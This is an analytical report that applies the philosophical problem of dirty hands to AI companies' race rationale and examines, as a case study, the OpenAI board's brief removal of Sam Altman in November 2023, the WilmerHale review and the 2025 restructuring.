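# Whether Company Boards and Trusts Can Hold Racing AI Leaders to Account

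## What the dirty-hands tradition asks of an outside judge

Several companies are building artificial intelligence that their own chief executives call dangerous. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People at both have defended their speed with versions of the race rationale, the argument that somebody will soon build very capable AI whatever any one company does, so it is better if a careful company gets there before a careless or hostile one.

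The defense of racing is an argument from necessity, a kind of argument that political philosophers have long studied under the name of dirty hands. A leader has dirty hands after doing something morally wrong because the alternative seemed worse, and remains guilty of the wrong. Most of the literature concerns princes, ministers and revolutionaries, but one of its claims applies fairly directly to company heads, which is that the leader's own conscience cannot settle the matter, so someone else has to judge. External judgment here means an assessment of the leader's conduct that has consequences and is made by someone other than the leader or the leader's subordinates. For an AI company, the candidates include a board of directors, a trust that appoints directors, outside auditors, courts, legislatures and regulators. Whether the private bodies among them can do the job depends on what the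 judgment has to accomplish.

### Walzer's two cases

The modern discussion goes back to *Political Action* (1973), by the political theorist Michael Walzer. He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer thinks no one can. He argues that an act of government may be exactly the right thing to do, judged by its consequences, and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

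Walzer invents two cases. In the first, a decent candidate needs the help of a dishonest ward boss (a local party organiser who controls votes) to win an election, and the boss wants a say over school construction contracts for the next four years in return. The candidate hates the idea. He wonders whether he is tempted for the sake of the cause or merely his own candidacy, and he knows that some people support him because they believe he would never make such a deal. Walzer thinks that if the election matters enough, the rest of us hope he will overcome his scruples and make the deal, and that we want him in particular to make it because he has those scruples.

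In the second, grimmer case, a politician wins office on a promise to end a colonial war and travels to the colonial capital to negotiate. Terrorists are bombing the city. His first decision is whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where other bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, though he believes that torture is always wrong. For Walzer he is now guilty, and feeling sad about it is not enough. Walzer writes that someone who was only a politician "would pretend that [his hands] were clean". This man's willingness to acknowledge and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is still a good man.

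Many philosophers think this is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* sets out Kai Nielsen's view that a leader who faces two evils should pick the lesser one, and may then feel guilty without being guilty. Walzer replies that people do not treat moral rules as rough guides that stop applying when the consequences favor breaking them. When people break a rule for good reasons, they offer excuses as well as justifications, and an excuse, unlike a justification, admits fault. This dispute matters less to the question of an outside judge than one might expect, because even on Nielsen's view somebody has to check that the leader did pick the lesser evil.

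By 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer had come to allow dirty hands only in a "supreme emergency", when the survival of a whole community is at stake. The deal with the ward boss and the ticking bomb case both fall well short of that.

### Who sets the penalty

Walzer finds three answers in older writers to the question of what should happen to such a leader afterwards. In Machiavelli's, the first, the founder of a republic must do terrible things, and if he succeeds, people come to agree that the result was worth it or forget the crimes. Machiavelli names no penalty and doesn't say what his hero thinks of himself.

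The second comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. Weber's leader knowingly uses violence, does bad in order to do good, gives up his soul and suffers for it ever after. Walzer both admires and distrusts this figure. A suffering servant says that nobody else can know what he goes through for his duty, and Walzer agrees, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". We suspect such people of masochism or hypocrisy, and we are sometimes right.

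The third answer comes from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about Russian terrorists who kill and then go willingly to execution by the despotic government they are fighting. Walzer finds the play extreme but takes from it a doctrine he calls sensible, that the leader commits a specific crime and must suffer a specific penalty, after which his hands are about as clean as human hands can be. He compares this with civil disobedience, where the protester breaks a law for moral reasons and accepts the punishment. But the state stands ready to punish the protester, whereas when rulers break moral rules for reasons of state, "no one provides the punishment".

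Walzer still prefers Camus's view, mainly because it makes people imagine a penalty that fits the crime and so look hard at the crime itself. Only prudence limits the crimes of Machiavelli's prince. Only his own capacity for suffering limits Weber's hero, though our capacity for suffering should be the limit. But Walzer proposes no institution to impose the penalty. He can think of no authority to entrust with that task other than the priest and the confessional, so he leaves it to citizens to keep the moral stakes high through argument and political activity.

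Sincere guilt does not fill the gap, because it still leaves the politician to judge whether his own act was necessary. That judgment depends on estimates of how likely the disaster is, whether anything milder would prevent it, and whether the wrongful act will work. In the torture case the politician makes all of these estimates himself, including the guess that the prisoner probably knows something. Someone who stands to gain from one answer can shade each estimate a little without lying, and so can nearly always find that the act was necessary. Walzer's politician always stands to gain, since he cannot serve the public without also winning power and glory. This is the reason for the old legal maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause, which applies to honest people as much as to dishonest ones.

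The leader also cannot wait for events to vindicate the choice. Walzer takes that idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and rejects it. Outcomes have many causes, and some of them are luck. Walzer says history "has no powers of absolution", though the victims might forgive the leader if things turn out well.

In *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*, Stephen de Wijze (2014) defends the leader's private judgment against critics who want public procedures to replace it altogether. He argues that emergencies require speed when information is scarce, so deliberation in advance is often impossible, and that in a democracy the leader must justify the decision to the public afterwards. That seems right about a bomb due to explode tomorrow, but the argument is much weaker for a decision that a company renews over years, with time to consult people outside it.

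The philosophers Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels object to punishing people for dirty hands. If the act was necessary, and in some sense right, blame looks out of place. If citizens wanted the act done, shaming the one person who did it also looks hypocritical. This objection is strong when the act was necessary, but someone has to establish that first, and the leader is badly placed to do it.

### The race rationale as a plea of necessity

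In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI reasoned that to affect how advanced AI changes society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried about a late race with no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building advanced AI first. The promise implies that the projects to beat were those without these qualities. Anthropic states its reasoning more bluntly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

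This has most of the features that de Wijze finds in every case of dirty hands: a conflict with no clean way out, a moral motive, an attempt to bring about the lesser evil, and a violation of something people rightly value. The violation here is that a company exposes a very large number of people, without their consent, to a risk the company itself rates as grave. The remaining feature is what philosophers call a moral remainder, a wrong left over even when the choice was correct. The companies offer less here, because if a careful company at the frontier is simply better than the alternative, it has nothing to answer for. Anthropic partly acknowledges a remainder. In the same constitution, it concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and it accepts responsibility for its actions regardless. That is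 close to Weber's position, and it still leaves the company to decide what consequences it should bear.

The necessity is also harder to verify than in Walzer's example, because the head of an AI company is forecasting what rivals would do with a lead, and racing may itself make them hurry. The stakes might meet Walzer's later and stricter test, since some of these executives speak of threats to human survival, but people dispute whether building faster is the only way to counter such a threat.

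One can object that none of this is dirty hands, because the leader chose to enter the race and holds no public office. The first point has some force. A minister may inherit a war, whereas someone who founds an AI company adds a competitor to the race that later serves as the excuse. But Walzer stresses that both of his politicians also chose their predicament by going into politics, and he does not think that dissolves it. Choosing freely makes the leader answerable for the circumstances as well as the act. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an appeal to necessity should "ring hollow" unless the person making it also tries to change the conditions that produced it. For an AI company, that would mean, for instance, working for limits that bind both its rivals and itself.

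A more serious objection is that AI executives do not hold public office. Dennis Thompson (2018), in *Political Ethics*, argues that a democratic leader with dirty hands acts in the citizens' name and with their implicit approval, and that a decision without democratic legitimacy is an abuse of power rather than a moral dilemma. Nobody elected the head of OpenAI or Anthropic. But Walzer grants that people can get their hands dirty in private life, and Thompson notes that similar problems arise in corporate roles, though less often and in milder forms. Walzer also gives three reasons why politics is the most dramatic case: politicians claim to act for others while serving themselves, they rule over others, and they use violence. The first reason applies to an AI executive who claims to act for humanity and stands to gain money and power by succeeding. The second applies in part, since Walzer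 also worries that rulers put us in danger by taking risks for our greater good, but the third does not apply.

The objection seems right that a company head lacks a minister's mandate, but wrong about what follows. Without a mandate he has one less excuse for putting people at risk, and those people are no safer. That strengthens the case for having someone else judge him. Thompson's argument may suggest that this judge must be answerable to the public, but the case is stronger either way.

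### Answering to a forum

Walzer named no one to punish leaders with dirty hands. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, describes what someone in that role would have to do. Bovens was writing about the European Union, and expiation is secondary for him, though he notes that calling people to account in public can give them a chance to repent, make amends and be forgiven. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

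Bovens's definition of accountability excludes much of what companies offer, because it requires both possible consequences and a forum. He holds that the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes it, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He counts fines, resignations, vetoes and ruinous publicity, and he allows a different body to impose them, as when a parliament acts on an ombudsman's report. He does not treat transparency as accountability, because publishing something does not guarantee that anyone in particular will scrutinise it. Posting a safety report online gives a forum useful material but does not create one. Bovens does accept obligations that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits, which is generous because an actor can often withdraw from them.

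Deciding who should appear before the forum is also difficult. Large organisations spread decisions over so many people that it becomes hard to say who did what, which Thompson calls the problem of many hands. He does not accept this as an excuse for those at the top. An official who could not have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake may still be responsible if mistakes of that kind were probable. His example is a workplace where strong incentives to finish as fast as possible raise the risk to safety, and it applies equally well to an AI race.

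Bovens deliberately sets a low bar for what counts as accountability. A relationship either meets his definition or doesn't, but he treats its quality as a matter of degree. Where the fear is abuse of power, he asks whether the forum can uncover the facts and whether its sanctions are strong enough to deter.

### Five conditions

The five conditions below are this report's own synthesis of arguments by Walzer, Thompson and Bovens, none of whom wrote a checklist for judging the head of a company. Another reader of the same texts could reasonably arrive at four or six.

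1. The judge can learn the facts without depending on the judged. Bovens's demand for powers of inquiry is the source, together with the point that a plea of necessity rests on estimates the leader has made. Someone buying a house sends a surveyor up to look at the roof, because the seller's description may be accurate and may not.

2. The judge's position and money do not depend on the judged. Thompson (2007), in *Overcoming the Conflict of Interest in Congressional Ethics*, takes up the United States Congress, whose members discipline one another. As he told a Wilson Center audience, the conflict there is not financial: members depend on their colleagues to get things done. Dependence can therefore be a matter of goodwill as well as pay. A football referee whom the home club hires match by match may be perfectly fair, but the visitors have no reason to believe it.

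3. The judge has standing to speak for those who bear the risk. Standing means a forum's right to judge on their behalf, and it follows from Thompson's insistence that the leader acts in other people's name and from Walzer's that the limit on a leader's crimes should be our capacity for suffering. If a driver knocks down a cyclist, the driver's brother cannot forgive him for it, however wise and impartial the brother is.

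4. The judge publishes reasons. This one has the thinnest support in the texts, since Bovens puts the duty to explain on the actor and says little about the forum's. But he values public proceedings because they teach others in similar positions what people expect of them, and Walzer wants a leader's suffering to find social expression because that reinforces the sense that certain acts are wrong. A secret verdict can do neither. When a school expels a pupil and won't say why, the other pupils have to guess at the rule and the parents cannot tell whether the head teacher was fair.

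5. The judge can impose a consequence that holds. Here the list is stricter than Bovens, who would count a bad week in the newspapers. Walzer's determinate penalty is the model, and Thompson told the same Wilson Center audience that without credible enforcement the public will have no confidence in the process. A parent who confiscates the car keys while a spare set hangs by the door has not done much. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023, but he was back in the job within days.

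The first two conditions are hard to meet together. The people who know most about a company tend to work there or sit on its board, and they also have the most to lose by offending its head. An outsider is independent but learns little until someone can make the company open its files. No single body has to meet every condition. Bovens's ombudsman cannot sanction anyone but still matters, because a parliament reads the reports and can act on them. An auditor with good access but no authority could do the same for an AI company, provided that somebody with authority receives the findings and has a duty to respond.

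## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board, unlike Bovens's ombudsman, could impose a sanction itself. It could dismiss Altman by majority vote without anyone else's consent. It announced his dismissal on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise capital. Investors and employees took stakes in the company, but the nonprofit's board still governed it. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the governing body for all its activities and described advancing the mission as the board's fundamental responsibility. This arrangement lasted until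 OpenAI restructured in 2025.

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, so directors who fire a chief executive the shareholders like can expect to lose their seats. OpenAI's investors did not elect its directors, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, had no vote. The directors chose their own successors. Most directors were independent and owned no equity in OpenAI. On paper, the board could make a decision that cost the investors everything if it believed the mission required it.

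Three of the board's nine members left during 2023, and nobody replaced them. The six who remained were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Altman was not going to vote himself out and Brockman was his ally, so a majority for removal required all four of the others.

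Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had not thought it feasible until the run of departures left most of the board no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a serious blunder for Altman to have left the seats empty when he knew plenty of qualified people who would have backed him. If Altman had found three friendly directors that year, the same complaints would probably never have come to a vote. A board that can judge its chief executive only when his supporters happen to have left is a less reliable check on him than its founding documents suggest.

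### From the vote to the reinstatement

The four directors voted on Thursday 16 November. They told almost nobody in advance apart from their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them, as Toner explained in a 2024 podcast interview that appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. OpenAI announced the decision on Friday. Altman would step down as chief executive and leave the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive immediately, and Brockman would give up the chair but stay at the company. The directors explained in two sentences that a review had concluded Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and that the board had lost confidence in him.

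Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left with him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

Over the weekend the executives turned against the directors. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which they told the board that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that letting the company collapse would be consistent with it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that at one meeting Murati and other executives gave the directors thirty minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit.

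In the same two days, the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever remembered a call with Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei about a proposal under which Anthropic would also take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know who had approached whom. He was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

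On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. On Monday 20 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group. By then OpenAI's employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to resign and follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, though Sutskever had voted for the dismissal four days earlier.

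The counts of signatures vary slightly. Bret Taylor, who became board chair as a result of that week, later said over 95 percent of employees wanted Altman back. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a very short summary of evidence from a later trial, reports more than 750 signatures. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees, so by either figure nearly everyone signed.

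The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the new members were Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The two sides also agreed to an outside investigation. Toner points out that employees had heard the only options were a board picked by Altman, with no accountability, or the end of the company, and that neither happened.

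### The evidence on Altman's candor

The directors gave no examples in November. Most of what the public knows about their reasons comes from Toner's interview, from Hagey's reporting in 2025 and from *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor among those who testified after the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. The trial evidence about Altman's honesty therefore came out in a lawsuit the directors had not brought, and many of the witnesses had a stake in the dispute. Musk, Murati and Sutskever all have AI companies that compete or may compete with OpenAI.

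The simplest complaint concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner says the board learned about from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that it had not been told about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). OpenAI has grounds to discount her testimony, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But her account agrees with Toner's, and Taylor did not contest the point when he replied to Toner in 2024. It is less clear what this proves about Altman. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and hardly anyone there expected it to become so popular, so he may not have thought the board needed to know.

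The startup fund is more awkward for Altman. Hagey reported that the directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner adds that he regularly described himself to them as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Altman answered that the ownership was temporary, that he had arranged it for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit. Even if all of that is true, he should have told the directors he owned the fund when he said he had no financial interest.

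The complaints about safety reviews matter most for the question of an outside judge, because they concern the facts a judge would need about risk. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint committee, the deployment safety board, to review models before release. By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that this committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Toner says the board received inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible to know how well they worked. The claim about the three enhancements is better evidence than a general impression of someone's character, because whether the committee approved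 them is a matter of fact.

In another episode involving the safety board, Murati testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip its review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Mowshowitz's summary of the facts in Hagey's article describes what appears to be the same incident. It identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and says the company's head lawyer denied having said the model could skip the review. Mowshowitz thinks the decision to skip the review was defensible and objects instead to the misreporting of what the lawyer said.

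Altman also tried to get Toner off the board. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that cast Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's. Toner says this enraged Altman (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, but McCauley had said no such thing. Altman had an arguable case against Toner without this claim about McCauley. Sutskever found the paper close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point he supported her departure. If Hagey's account is right, the chief executive was trying to change the membership of the board that oversaw him by misreporting one director's view to another.

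The 52-page memo behind the dismissal is weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email after the independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer took him through the memo, Sutskever said that he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo story, and that it had not occurred to him to talk to the other people he named. He had also written that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Toner has repeated the claim, but Paul Graham, who co-founded Y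 Combinator, disputes it.

Under questioning, Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of Altman, he said no. At the trial he again confirmed the memo's central accusation, and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had collected evidence for about a year. This is a little hard to reconcile with his deposition, in which he said that he had considered the removal for a year and that the directors had asked for the memo. Still, his testimony went against his financial interest, because he held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left.

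Much therefore depends on Murati's testimony. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, that he was at times deceptive with her, and that he undermined her as technology chief. She also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared the company would blow up. These positions are consistent, since she could think Altman was deceptive and still believe that removing him that week would do more harm than good. Her reluctance to see him removed probably makes her evidence against him more credible, because she was not looking for reasons to get rid of him.

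Altman denies dishonesty, though he disputes his intent more than the events. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, describe him rejecting his former colleagues' testimony under questioning by Musk's lawyer. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he criticised how the board removed him, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

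The directors had good reason to think they could not rely on what Altman told them. Several people with different interests describe the same habit, and at least two of the examples (the fund and the GPT-4 approvals) concern facts rather than impressions. It is harder to say whether he set out to deceive them about safety, because carelessness could explain some of the episodes.

### The WilmerHale review

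On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the removal. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. They looked at issues the old board had known about and others they found themselves. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete and released a summary of a few paragraphs.

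WilmerHale found that the statement of 17 November had accurately recounted the old board's decision and its reasons. It found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors and customers. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

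The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal leaves open whether a reasonable board would have removed him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of requiring it. OpenAI has published no answer from WilmerHale to that question. The summary also included no finding on whether Altman had in fact misled the directors. WilmerHale's confirmation that the directors' statement gave their real reasons shows only that they believed what they said.

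The finding about product safety, which Taylor relied on in his reply to Toner, rebuts the popular story that the directors panicked over a technical breakthrough. Toner rejects that story too, and the finding is compatible with her main complaint. She claimed that the directors could not find out whether the safety processes worked, because the person who told them about those processes was unreliable. She never claimed that a particular product was unsafe. So the board never judged the race rationale or whether Altman was right to move as fast as he did, and instead dismissed him for making such judgments impossible.

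The review's independence is open to question, though nobody has shown that the lawyers softened their findings. Taylor and Summers had received their seats in the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but also that he was too far removed to assess the investigation. A bigger problem was that if WilmerHale had concluded that the dismissal was right, the new board would have had to either ignore its own lawyers or restart the crisis it existed to end. Simon Gaugush, a litigator at another firm, was already saying the probe "feels more like a showpiece" for investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. He was guessing from outside, but his guess is consistent with the board's incentives.

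After hearing the findings, the committee recommended that the board endorse the rehiring, and the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. The board also announced that Altman would regain his seat, and that it was adding three outside directors, tightening its conflict-of-interest policy and setting up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not released the report to employees, the press or the public. When Taylor cited the review against Toner two months later, outsiders could not check whether his summary was fair.

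### Why a valid decision did not hold

Nobody has seriously disputed that the four directors had the legal power to remove Altman. They lost because that power covered very little beyond his job. An AI company consists mostly of people who can build models and the computers they use to do it. OpenAI's employees could resign, and the computers belonged to Microsoft.

Employees had a strong financial reason to want the dismissal undone. Many held equity and were about to be able to sell some of it to outside investors, in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. A company in chaos could not have completed that sale. The independent directors were independent because they had no equity, but this also meant they were asking hundreds of people to bear a loss they would not share.

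Employees had reasons besides money to sign. Toner says that they also loved their teams and cared about the work, and that many were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. The fear is difficult to test, because a signature given out of fear looks the same as a willing one. OpenAI's exit agreements offer some support for it. In 2024 they were found to contain a clause that could strip departing employees of their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he was embarrassed. But fear alone is unlikely to explain why nearly every employee signed, and Sutskever, at least, had a different reason.

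Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign credible. A threat of mass resignation is usually a bluff, because people who quit lose their salaries and the project they care about. These employees could leave together and continue the same work under Altman. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

The offer also weakened the only threat the directors had left, which was to let OpenAI fail. Toner thought the mission allowed it. In principle she had a point, since a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity might do best to close a company that endangers it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree. But if OpenAI had failed that week, most of its researchers would have gone on building the same systems at Microsoft, which had neither a nonprofit board nor the Charter. The race rationale therefore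 applied to the directors too, since stopping their own company would mainly have removed the one layer of oversight on the work. A collapse might have delayed the researchers by some months and scattered a few of them, but it would not have made the work much more cautious.

The directors' near silence made all of this worse. Executives and employees knew what they stood to lose but not what Altman had done. Mowshowitz, following Hagey, thinks the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, because anyone who saw the examples of Altman's conduct would have guessed that they came from her. Yet the directors did not explain their decision to Murati either, even as they asked her to run the company. Others offered their own explanations, and the one that spread was that people frightened of AI had staged a coup. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

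The directors had also not lined up a successor. Their announcement praised Murati as uniquely qualified, but she wanted Altman back and was in touch with him. When he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Shear was an outsider whom the staff had no reason to follow. The board held talks with Anthropic, but it seems to have been looking for a leader only after removing Altman. With each day that nobody credible was in charge, Altman's return looked more like the only way to save the company, and Sutskever testified that this was why he changed sides. The other three still had a majority of the remaining board without him, but the company would soon have collapsed if they had held out.

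### Whether the board simply acted badly

A more mundane explanation is that four inexperienced directors botched a difficult job. Much of the evidence supports this. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters. He had suggested in his memo that the board talk to particular employees, and he does not know whether anyone did. WilmerHale faulted the directors for removing Altman without an inquiry or a hearing. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the alleged conduct obliged any responsible board to dismiss Altman, says the directors handled it terribly and Altman won because his opponents played badly.

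One way to test the explanation is to correct the mistakes and ask what would have changed.

The directors did not hear Altman's side before removing him because they thought he would use the warning to defeat them. Sutskever said he withheld the memo from Altman because "he would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions. Given the alleged attempt to remove Toner, that fear was reasonable. But the board could have suspended Altman on full pay while outside lawyers investigated, which would have given him a hearing without leaving him in control of the company. Employees might still have rebelled, but they would have found it harder to oppose an inquiry than a dismissal.

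The board could have published examples. This would probably have helped more than any other correction, since some employees had their own bad experiences with Altman and could have rallied around the examples. It would also have exposed Murati and perhaps invited a lawsuit.

The board could have secured the support of Microsoft and the senior executives beforehand, which might well have prevented the job offer and the thirty-minute ultimatum. But it could then have dismissed the chief executive only if the company's largest investor and his own subordinates agreed, and the nonprofit existed so that the mission would not depend on investors' approval.

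The blunders explain why the directors lost so quickly and completely, and a more skillful board might have won. But it would have needed the consent of the people who stood to lose money, and the next board would have needed it again. The share sale would have been pending however well the directors behaved. Mistakes also had unusually serious consequences. When a higher court throws out a decision because a regulator or lower court failed to hold a proper hearing, the regulator or judge can start again and do it correctly. Three of the four directors lost their seats, and with them any chance to repeat the process properly. A single case cannot show how much weight each explanation deserves, but the two are compatible, since an institution that can survive only if its members never make a procedural error is badly designed.

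### The five conditions

The board had very little information about the company until the autumn of 2023. It had no staff or auditors of its own that anyone has described, and it relied mainly on Altman, whom it was supposed to oversee, for information. It learned more only because two insiders, one of them Murati, decided to talk. According to Hagey, after Murati criticised Altman directly, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she promised not to take her feedback to the board. The hotline that OpenAI set up in 2024 should help a little, although employees must still trust whoever answers it.

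The three outside directors were more independent than most company boards, since none of them could profit from keeping Altman. The fourth vote came from Sutskever, who worked for Altman, held equity and had a grievance. Hagey reported that Sutskever began looking to replace Altman after Altman promised both him and Pachocki control of the research direction. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and the marriage between Holden Karnofsky, once associated with that funder, and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. These connections do not show that Toner was biased, but she had just praised Anthropic in print, and by Sutskever's account she was the director most supportive of handing OpenAI to it. Directors who oversee one AI company need to be independent of its competitors too, and to be seen as independent.

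The board's authority rested entirely on law. Its duty was to humanity, but no one outside the boardroom had chosen the directors or could vote them out, and most of the people they acted for had never heard of them. This did not matter while everybody accepted the structure. But once more than 700 employees and the largest investor rejected the decision, the directors had no constituency to turn to for support, as an elected minister could turn to voters.

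Neither the board that removed Altman nor its successor published adequate reasons. The first gave a two-sentence explanation, and the second did not publish the WilmerHale report. The public has learned more about the case from a podcast, a book excerpt and a competitor's lawsuit than from OpenAI.

Altman's removal as chief executive lasted four days, but he stayed off the board until March 2024 and had to accept an investigation, a heavier sanction than many chief executives face. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo was still on the board when Altman returned.

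## OpenAI's safety committee after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's directors tried to hold Altman to account in 2023 by dismissing him, but the dismissal lasted only four days. The company now relies on a committee of the nonprofit's board, which has the more modest power to hold back individual models. Two state attorneys general wrote the committee's powers into the terms of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A delayed launch hurts employees and investors much less than losing the chief executive, so the committee should meet less resistance than the old board did. Its decisions also bear more directly on the race rationale, because each release is partly a decision about how fast to go.

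### The Foundation and the company

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation and its business had become OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The Foundation owned 26 percent of the new company when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors owned the rest. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

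The Foundation has only a 26 percent stake in the PBC but controls it through a special class of shares, Class N, whose terms OpenAI confirmed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). As the holder of these shares, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. As in 2023, Microsoft and the other investors therefore have no say in who sits on the board.

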